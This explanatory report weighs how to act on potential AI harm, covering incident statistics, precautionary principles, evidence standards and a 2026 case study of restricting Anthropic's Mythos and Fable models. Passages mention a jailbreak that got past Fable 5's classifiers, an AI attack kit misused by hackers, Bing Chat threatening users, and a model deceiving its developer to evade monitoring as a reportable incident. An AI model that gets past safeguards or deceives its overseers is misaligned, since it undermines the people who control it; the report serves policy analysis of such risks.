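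If two incident databases were independent, we could use their overlap to estimate roughly how many incidents they miss. Suppose one lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 10 appear in both. The second contains a sixth of the incidents in the first, so if it contains a sixth of all incidents, the true total is about 300. Real databases often rely on the same news stories, which makes them overlap more than independent ones would, so the true total would be higher than this estimate.

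A total is also a poor measure of how much harm AI has done, because an incident can be almost any size. In one case in the study, Google's chatbot told a student to die. In another, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Each counts as one incident. A rising total also doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If incidents double while use triples, incidents per use fall by a third.

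### What four quiet years show

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Suppose that nobody had carried out a serious biological attack with AI's help in the four years since. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/*n*, which in this case is about 0.75 attacks a year.

The rule estimates how high the attack rate could be before a period without attacks would be very surprising. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the upper bound on *r* is about 3/*n*. After four years without attacks, the bound is 0.75 attacks a year. Even at that rate, which would average three attacks in four years, there is a 5% chance of seeing none.

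The figure of 0.75 attacks a year is an upper bound, not the likely rate. Four years without an attack are about 19 times as likely at a rate of one attack a century as at 0.75 a year, so they are good evidence against frequent attacks. But they barely help to distinguish between low rates, because they are only about 4% more likely at one attack in a thousand years than at one a century. Lowering the upper bound to one a century would take 300 years without an attack.

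The rule also assumes that the danger has stayed the same, which is false for AI. The models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026, so a lack of attacks in 2023 is weak evidence about today's risk. An NCSC article from 1 December 2026 is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If the first model that could substantially help an attacker had come out only three months before that article, *n* would be a quarter of a year and the upper bound would be 12 attacks a year. Even those three months might not count, because an attacker would need time to learn the work and get equipment. Anyone who cites a period without attacks should therefore start counting from when a model became capable enough and available to the people who might misuse it.

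The bound also holds only if people would notice the event and trace it to AI. If investigators would recognise only half of the AI-assisted attacks, the bound after four years doubles to 1.5 a year. A failed attempt in someone's garage could go unnoticed. Everyone would notice a large epidemic, but investigators might still never find out whether the attacker had used a model.

### When precautions prevent the harm

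In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they couldn't distinguish 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion finding and fixing this fault. When 1 January 2000 passed with only minor failures, some people said the repairs had worked, while others said there had never been much danger. As with the closed footbridge, the lack of serious failures is consistent with both explanations.

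The year 2000 bug was real. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired program and see whether it failed, and some programs did. These tests were better evidence than the lack of serious failures on 1 January 2000. A few faults also escaped repair. In 2000, a medical laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and over 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so some of the spending elsewhere was probably unnecessary, though the less prepared countries also benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made.

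The same problem arises when a company blocks dangerous biological requests and no attack follows. The safeguards may have stopped an attack, or the people making the requests may have been unable to carry one out. Testing a model with its safeguards off is the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward. Active Site's trial did this with mid-2025 models and found no large benefit to novices, so safeguards on those models had probably not prevented many novices from making viruses.

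Cases without the precaution are also useful evidence. In hacking, people could download capable open models and remove their safeguards, and attackers used such models within months. This is evidence that some people were willing to attack and that more accessible tools let them do more. The absence of a similar wave of attacks in biology is less reassuring, because a biological attack takes much longer to prepare and far fewer people have a motive for one, since criminals can make money from stolen data but not from an epidemic.

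### Whether AI caused the rise

More attacks after a model's release don't prove that the model caused them. Developers released stronger models in 2026, but other things changed too. Artex, which is free, came out in July, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that people were misusing it within weeks. In Japan, hackers turned to suppliers that served many companies. After the first news reports, other companies may have looked harder for break-ins and found old ones. Any of these other changes could produce a rise in reported attacks in autumn, even without stronger models.

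People may also blame AI for problems it did not cause. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, outages disrupted Microsoft's services and several American agencies. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

For a single attack, an investigator first has to show that the attacker used AI. The best evidence is a record of the attacker's conversations with the model. A company like Anthropic has these records for its own service, but nobody has them for a model running on a criminal's computer. Without such a record, investigators look for traces. The FBI lists rapid decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some programs leave the word "artex" in the victim's logs. Attackers can remove such labels, and ordinary automated software can also be fast, so several traces together are better evidence than one.

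Next, the investigator has to ask what would have happened without AI. In the Mexican break-ins, how many of the nine agencies could the same hacker have attacked by hand in the same time? If he could have attacked only three, AI helped him reach the other six, but if he could have attacked all nine, AI only saved him some work.

The same mistake can affect statistics about groups of attackers. CSIS cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in each year, and attackers who used AI carried out 100 of them in the first year and 189 in the second. Attacks by AI users would have risen by 89%, even though the total hadn't changed. Existing criminals may simply have started using AI.

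A better method is to compare attacks that AI should make easier with attacks that it shouldn't affect. The following figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through websites, which AI can search quickly | 100 a month | 300 a month |
| Thefts of data by employees with legitimate access | 100 a month | 150 a month |

Thefts by employees have risen by half, perhaps because companies are reporting more. If better reporting had the same effect on website attacks, they would have risen to 150 a month without AI. That leaves 150 extra attacks a month that AI may have caused. The estimate is wrong if something else affected only the websites, such as a newly published flaw, or if employees also use AI to steal data. It would be more convincing if website attacks rose most where attackers could get the AI tools first.

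Researchers could also check whether attacks fall when attackers lose access to a tool. GitHub, which hosted Artex, removed it on 8 October. But ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet by 24 November, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, but the removal clearly didn't stop people from using the program, so a continued rise in attacks afterwards is weak evidence about whether Artex was the cause.

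Even good evidence that AI caused the autumn attacks would not show which AI model caused them. If the same attackers could have done as much with an older open model, the newest models added little. To find out, researchers would need to know which models the attackers used and how many of the break-ins they could have carried out with a weaker one. AI companies could provide part of this information for attackers who used illegally resold access, because those requests still passed through the companies' servers.

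## How to decide when potential harm is enough

In the autumn of 2026, nobody knew how many of the AI-assisted break-ins would have been possible with an older model, but governments and companies still had to decide which models to restrict. Anyone who regulates a new technology is likely to face this problem. They need a rule for acting on uncertain estimates, and people disagree about the rule at least as much as about the estimates.

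### Weighing the chance of harm against the cost

One rule is to compare expected values. A restriction is worth having if:

Chance of the harm × share of the harm prevented × loss > cost of the restriction

A restriction is worth its cost if the chance of harm is greater than that cost divided by the damage it would prevent if the harm occurred. Suppose misuse of a model would do £10 billion of damage, and limiting access would prevent 30% of that at a cost of £50 million. The limit is worth its cost if the chance of the damage is above about 1.7%. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, so that the limit would prevent only 5% of the damage, the threshold rises to 10%, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

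A hacking test helps estimate how likely harm is and how large the loss would be. It can't show how much of that harm a restriction would prevent, because that depends on what else attackers can get. It also can't show how much the restriction would hinder legitimate work, because that depends on who needs the model.

The cost should include any harm the restriction causes. If hospitals would have used the model to find and repair flaws, and losing it exposes them to another £100 million of expected damage, the cost rises to £150 million. At the original 30%, the threshold becomes 5%.

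Anderljung and Hazell propose a more detailed version for misuse, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from a system's misuses divided by the total benefit from its legitimate uses. The *targetedness ratio* is the share of misuse a measure stops divided by the share of legitimate use it stops. If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

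Suppose that for every 10,000 legitimate uses of a model, worth £10 each, one misuse does £50,000 of harm. The harm is half the benefit, so the value ratio is 0.5. A ban stops all use, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.5. It therefore destroys £2 of benefit for every £1 of harm it prevents. A filter that stops 80% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use has a targetedness ratio of 40 and a product of 20. Real filters can be much worse. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier for spotting AI-written text that had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. A misuse filter with the same error rates would have a product of only about 1.4, and might not repay the cost of building it.

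Expected value is a poor guide when nobody can estimate the chance of harm. Answers to Righetti's survey question about how many people would attempt a biological attack differed by a factor of 10,000. If estimates of the chance of harm run from 0.001% to 10% and the threshold is 1.7%, we can't use the calculation to decide whether to restrict the capability.

Some authorities also refuse to set a fixed rate for weighing health against money. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a European Commission statement from 2000 that cost-benefit analysis alone can't determine whether a precaution is proportionate. It also cites an EU court ruling that put public health ahead of economic interests.

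### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is an alternative when reliable odds are missing. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government can accept this and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

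The strong form goes further, calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even before science has established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A group of environmentalists, scientists, lawyers and officials endorsed this version in 1998 at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that it isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. The argument from potential harm is close to the strong form, but requires the possible harm to be grave.

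The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form gives no guidance. Restrictions carry risks too, so a rule against creating risks forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. For example, it would forbid every option for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Releasing the model might arm criminals, withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws that someone else will find, and giving it to selected companies might lead to a leak while still leaving everyone else exposed.

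Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people ignore some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so a new danger troubles them more than a cure that nobody discovers. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

This is a decisive objection to the strong form as a general rule, but it still allows narrower precautions. Sunstein himself compares spending on a small chance of disaster to buying insurance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* builds on his later "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which concerns worst cases to which regulators can't assign probabilities. As the paper interprets it, the principle would justify regulating AI to guard against threats to human existence, even without conclusive evidence.

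The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also limits precaution to catastrophe under *deep uncertainty*, where nobody has reliable probabilities. He would then choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, a rule he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner applies it only if the worst outcomes are both unacceptable and realistic, and the people choosing care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers increasingly favour principles of this kind for possible catastrophes.

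Many restrictions on AI fail that last condition. A general model may help doctors and programmers a great deal, so giving it up would be a serious loss. Restricting a specialised model for designing viruses comes closer to meeting the condition, if the few laboratories that need the model can use it on the developer's servers. Publishing its weights would then bring little extra benefit and create an unknown chance of an epidemic.

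The precautionary principle may face logical objections even under deep uncertainty. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of it conflict with other criteria for making decisions. Defenders replied that his results don't apply where probabilities are missing or values can't be compared. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to both cases.

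Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by requiring a precaution to be in proportion to the threat, which involves two tests. A review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that the first test, *consistency*, means a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. Suppose the version is "prevent any credible threat of serious attacks on hospitals". It can't recommend banning a model if the ban would itself leave hospitals open to serious attacks. It could still recommend giving hospitals' software suppliers the model a few months before anyone else, provided the early access creates no comparable threat. The second test, *efficiency*, requires choosing the precaution with the fewest bad side effects.

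Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a burden-of-proof rule that requires companies to research the dangers of their products. Many countries already treat medicines this way, requiring a drug company to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug. Regulators approve plenty of drugs, so the rule is not paralysing. But some patients die while they wait for approval of a drug that turns out to be good.

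A drug company can test a drug on people with the disease it treats, but no developer can test a general AI model for every use. Requiring developers to prove such a model safe would therefore amount to a ban. They could meet a narrower requirement, such as showing that a model does not significantly help novices make a virus. Even this may be hard, since Active Site's trial could not rule out a doubling.

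### Imagined disasters

Under an expected-value rule, almost any probability seems to justify action if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose someone claims that a new spreadsheet program will somehow kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and we give the claim one chance in a billion of being true. The expected loss is eight deaths. At $8.75 million a life, the figure Righetti uses, the rule would justify spending up to $70 million to prevent it. Such claims are easy to invent, and someone else can just as easily claim that the program will save everyone.

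The usual answer is that a threat must be credible before its size counts. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, finds that defenders and critics of the precautionary principle agree on this, and cites one philosopher who calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster accepts that a greater harm justifies action on weaker evidence, but only if the threat first meets a minimum standard. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks will ruin their health. There is no credible scientific basis for this fear, so it doesn't matter that the harm would be enormous if they were right.

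One version of the principle in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" that leads from the activity to the catastrophe. For a hacking model, people can check most of this mechanism. Testers have watched models find flaws, write exploits and take over simulated networks, and criminals have an obvious motive. A novice using AI to make a virus is also a plausible mechanism, but almost everyone in Active Site's trial failed at one of the core steps.

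Harm may never occur even when there is a plausible mechanism for it. OpenAI could explain exactly how spammers would use GPT-2, but no surge of fake news followed. A threat that meets the minimum standard is therefore worth studying, but a burdensome restriction needs some evidence about how likely or how large the harm is.

It can also be hard to tell whether a threat meets the standard. Hopster gives the example of a climate model that estimates an 18% chance of an ice sheet starting to collapse by 2050, but that may be inadequate. A regulator would have to decide whether to act on the 18% or on a lower or higher figure that allows for a bad model. The same question arises for Righetti's estimate of how much a future AI system would add to the risk of an epidemic. Doubts about his model are no reason to treat the added risk as zero, since it could also be higher than he estimates.

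### Whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them

While you are asleep, a neighbour loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at you and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and you never find out. Most people would say that he wronged you, even though your life goes on as it would have otherwise. If they are right, potential harm matters morally even when nobody is hurt.

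The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because people have an interest in being safe as well as in avoiding injury. But someone who is never hurt and never learns of the danger seems no worse off. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, answers this objection by appealing to autonomy. If someone hides traps in a field, you lose the option of crossing it safely, even if you never step on one.

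In the 1980s, Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out how hard it is to decide which risks wrong the people exposed to them. Lighting a gas stove to make coffee exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of an explosion, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrongs them. A right against every risk would forbid stoves and cars, and would be as paralysing as the strong precautionary principle. Any sensible version of the right has to consider how large the risk is, why someone imposes it, and whether the people exposed to it agreed or share in the benefit.

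Releasing a dangerous model puts people at risk who have never used it and had no say in its release. If the release gave each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying, each person would have little to complain about, but the expected toll would be eight deaths. The developer is also less directly responsible than the man with the revolver, because someone else must decide to attack.

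Withholding a model can also leave people at risk. Many philosophers think creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one. On that view, a developer is more to blame for releasing a dangerous model than for withholding a useful defence, even if the expected deaths are equal. The distinction is less helpful to a government, which has a duty to protect both the people a release would endanger and the people a withheld model could have protected. The ethics of risk gives a developer a strong reason to take precautions that burden it little and protect outsiders, but doesn't show how high a risk must be before the government should intervene.

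### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A company can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that removing an open-weight model from websites hinders casual misusers, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer may publish a safer version, but people can keep using the original.

When a decision is irreversible, waiting to learn more can be valuable even if acting now looks worthwhile. Suppose a company already sells access to a model and is considering publishing the weights. Publishing now would bring £200 million of extra benefit, and publishing after a six-month wait would bring £190 million. Either way, publication has a 10% chance of also causing £1 billion of damage. These invented figures give the following results.

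| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never publish | £0 |
| Publish now | £100 million |
| Wait, with tests that always reveal the danger | £171 million |
| Wait, with tests that reveal it half the time | £130.5 million |
| Wait, but learn nothing | £90 million |

Testing before release is better than publishing now, even if the tests miss half of the dangerous cases, and publishing now is better than never publishing. Waiting helps only because of what people learn from the tests, so a delay without testing just wastes £10 million. If the company could recall the weights at the first sign of trouble, it would have much less reason to wait.

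Before releasing an open-weight model, developers should test what it could do after other people modify it. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing open models more extensively than closed ones, because bad actors can retrain an open model and remove its protections. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained versions of them as an attacker might, and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability.

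Releasing a model's weights has benefits that hosted access can't fully match. Outside researchers can examine the model, people can use it without sending private data to a company, and developers with little money can adapt it to neglected languages. A release can't be undone, which makes a mistake about the danger more serious but doesn't cancel these benefits.

A temporary limit needs less proof than a ban because it usually costs less and makes a mistake easier to correct. In the example with £10 billion of possible damage, a limit that costs £50 million and prevents 30% of the damage is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 1.7%. A permanent ban that prevents 60% but costs £1 billion in lost benefits would need a chance of about 17%. The temporary limit prevents the 30% only if people use the time, for example to repair the flaws that the model can find.

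Temporary measures may also outlast the reasons for them. A government can reduce this risk by setting an end date, so that an extension requires a new decision, and by saying in advance what it wants to find out. The biologists who paused some DNA experiments in 1974 did something similar.

Restrictions can have irreversible effects as well. A small company that can't sell its product for six months may close for good, and a patient may die without a treatment that the model would have helped to find. But delaying a restriction can make later control harder. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the dilemma that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is difficult to change.

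Bommasani and colleagues give the early internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small, trusting community, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988, a student's experimental program spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained after the network became commercial, and they still harm consumers. Requiring better security early on might have cost little, whereas replacing the whole design later was impractical.

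### How much evidence to demand

Bengio and colleagues explain why more research often can't settle the evidence dilemma in time. Models improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Developers also know things about their models that they don't publish, so regulators may be the last to learn of a danger.

Critics of early regulation want to see observed harm, or at least a measured marginal risk, before governments impose new rules. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing rules alone until people understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. California governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on large AI models in 2024. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully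 estimate the probability of disaster from AI as capable as people, because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against.

The case for waiting is stronger than its opponents sometimes admit. A restriction immediately burdens identifiable people, who can't disprove the forecast behind it. Forecasters also make large mistakes, as they did about Active Site's trial. If a frightening forecast were enough to justify a restriction, the most alarmed forecaster would in effect set the policy.

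Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, often in favour of inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% (the 95% upper bound).

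Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers do, from process regulation, which governs *how* they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues would introduce process rules quickly when evidence is weak because these rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 measures include government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and whistleblower protection.

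Without rules that require a company to record the dangers it suspects, it may have good reason not to write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. Requiring companies to record dangers removes the advantage of not knowing about them.

Some developers object that these duties are burdensome and will lead to harsher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. Their answer about stricter rules is convincing, but their answer about the burden applies only to large companies. A small company might find 15 sets of documents a serious burden. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but it would risk missing a dangerous model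 that a small team had built cheaply.

Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which said that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. They complain that the article didn't disclose five authors' ties to industry. The omission is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. The two groups also disagree less than the tone of the criticism suggests, because both want more reporting and accept that drastic measures need better evidence.

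Bommasani later became a lead writer of the California report, which takes a middle position. It accepts predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argues that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. But it also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and where the evidence is inconclusive, it recommends measures that will produce more evidence.

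The nuclear example proves less than it seems to, because physicists can calculate the force of a bomb but nobody can calculate how many people will misuse a model. The California report shows that predictions can count as evidence, but not how much of this evidence would justify limiting what developers may release.

Bengio and colleagues point out that regulators who consider only marginal risk may accept a series of models that each add a little to the risk from earlier ones, and end up with a much larger total risk. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% altogether. Regulators can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the risk in a particular year.

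In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that regulators should concentrate on things that AI makes newly possible, such as helping people without scientific training to develop biological weapons. He would leave familiar problems that AI makes worse, such as misleading media, to existing law. This approach would spare most harmless products, but the line between new and familiar dangers is hard to draw, as Frazier acknowledges in the case of privacy, and a large enough increase in a familiar danger can be worse than a new one. The attacks of autumn 2026 exploited old weaknesses with a new degree of automation, and did their damage partly because there were so many attacks.

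The evidence required should depend on how restrictive the measure is. A duty to report dangers imposes little burden, and a legislature can repeal it, so a plausible explanation of how the harm could happen may be enough. A temporary limit on access needs evidence that the model can do the dangerous thing and that people can't easily get the same help elsewhere. A permanent ban may prevent large benefits, so governments should require much stronger evidence about the likely harm, unless the system has so little legitimate use that almost nothing would be lost.

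### When to limit the capability itself

Even when the evidence justifies acting, it may be better to leave the capability unrestricted and strengthen defences or punish misuse. Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions for limiting a capability help with this choice.

*Later measures are not enough.* States restrict access to nuclear weapons partly because defending against them is so hard, and because threatening to retaliate could lead to a wider war. This condition is met more clearly in biology, where a vaccine may come too late, than in hacking, where defenders can repair many flaws in time.

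*The harm is large.* When the harm is large compared with the benefits, society would lose little if the capability disappeared. Even when the benefits are larger, as with drug-discovery software that can also design poisons, a large harm justifies spending a lot of money on a narrow limit that preserves the benefits.

*The limit is narrow.* This is often the hardest condition to meet. A filter on an image generator may block an innocent request about the breaststroke but allow a violent picture if the user describes blood as red liquid. A filter may also be unable to tell a *spear phishing* message, which a fraudster tailors to one victim, from an ordinary marketing email.

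A narrow measure may leave the capability intact and make misuse easier to catch. For example, an invisible watermark in AI-generated pictures can help a social network label them without stopping anyone from making them. A developer can also look for accounts that repeatedly produce suspicious messages, which is better evidence of fraud than any single message. These measures work best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because people who have the model's weights can often switch these measures off.

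The conditions don't directly address whether attackers could get the capability elsewhere. Anderljung and Hazell say that reducing the number of people able to do harm is desirable even if some train their own models. This is true when training a substitute is difficult, but if anyone can download one, a restriction prevents a much smaller share of the harm and may no longer be worth its drawbacks.

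### What triggers action under current rules

Companies and governments rarely repeat this whole analysis for each new model. They choose a trigger in advance, such as a level of capability, an amount of computing power or a reported incident.

Most of the capability triggers are in companies' own safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many contain "if-then commitments" to apply certain safeguards if a model has a particular dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues quote the thresholds that two companies used in early 2025. Anthropic required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One of Google's thresholds was a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google also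 set an earlier alert level to give itself time to prepare, which its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed.

Since tests are imprecise, a company also has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This approach requires proof that a model is safe, as Sachs recommends, but without that proof the company adds filters and security measures. It can justify these on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

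Capability triggers take effect before anyone is hurt, which matters most for rare disasters. But the company usually defines the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The threshold's wording can also be disputed, since it is unclear whether a model that makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed gives them "significant" help.

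Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, because that amount is easy to measure before the model exists. The amount is a rough guide to danger, and has become rougher now that developers can improve a model's results by using more computing when it runs. Casper and colleagues still defend such thresholds for process rules. If a process rule wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban with the same mistake would keep people from using the model.

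An incident trigger applies only after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also counts it as an incident, even if no one is hurt, when a model outside a test deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

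Reports are most useful for harms that are frequent and noticeable. A regulator that received hundreds of reports of AI-assisted break-ins could see within months which safeguards were failing. Bommasani and colleagues add that existing agencies may already have the power to address the problems reported. The first report of an epidemic that might happen once a century could come too late, so an incident trigger can't replace a capability trigger.

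The two states partly combine the approaches, because both also require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. This lets outsiders see which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it has promised to do about them. Each company still writes its own framework, so a company that sets high thresholds could comply with the law while releasing a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back.

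## A worked case: the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026

Anthropic and the American government both restricted Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. Anthropic chose who could use them and for what, and the government kept everyone from using the newest ones for almost three weeks in June. Neither publicly cited an attack carried out with the models, so both based their restrictions on potential harm.

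| Date | Event | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | About 50 selected organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 200 selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls | No customers |
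| 26 June | The department approves a list of users | Mythos 5: listed American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after the department withdraws the controls | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: listed American organisations |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2: the public. Mythos 5.2: organisations that apply and qualify |

### Project Glasswing

Under Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase used Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a model as good. Outside tests later confirmed the model's capability. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

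Mythos was also briefly ahead of anything else available to attackers. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Some were quicker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook Mythos in September, and by November anyone could download a Chinese model about as good as Mythos 5. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of about seven months at most.

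The first partners used some of that time well, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws, although checking and repairing them took much longer than finding them. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had them by June. That share, at most one in a thousand, understates the protection because other people rely on the partners' software. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

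The restriction mainly burdened defenders outside the programme, such as a hospital that maintains its own software, and Anthropic, which gave up sales. Nobody lost a product they were already using, and Anthropic could admit more users whenever it liked. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions that outsiders still reached the model without permission in April, using information from a data breach.

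Glasswing still meets the standard for a temporary limit because tests had shown the capability, attackers had no easy substitute, and defenders made good use of the delay.

### Fable 5 and its filters

On 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that a public release would need strong safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The work was therefore well under way on 2 June, but launching only a week later made it easy to doubt that the safeguards were ready.

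Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check what users ask and what the model writes. If something looks like hacking or dangerous biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

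Most of the people the classifiers flag must be innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and the classifiers catch 99% of criminals and trigger in 5% of all sessions. They would flag 500 of every 10,000 sessions, about 499 of them from honest users. The filter could still be worthwhile. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, its targetedness ratio is about 20, so the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks if unfiltered misuse would do at least a twentieth as much harm as legitimate use does good. Flagged honest users also lose only part of the benefit, because a weaker model answers them.

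Fable 5's safety depended on its filters, whereas Mythos Preview's had depended on choosing trustworthy users. A method of getting past the filters is called a *jailbreak*, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. The American government, Britain's AISI and private companies helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

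If the filters worked, Fable 5 gave attackers little they couldn't get from existing models. There was no harm on record when Anthropic released it. The release was only partly reversible, because Anthropic could switch the model off within hours but could not take back an exploit that someone had already copied from it.

### The government's case

Within days, researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House heard about it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown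 and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

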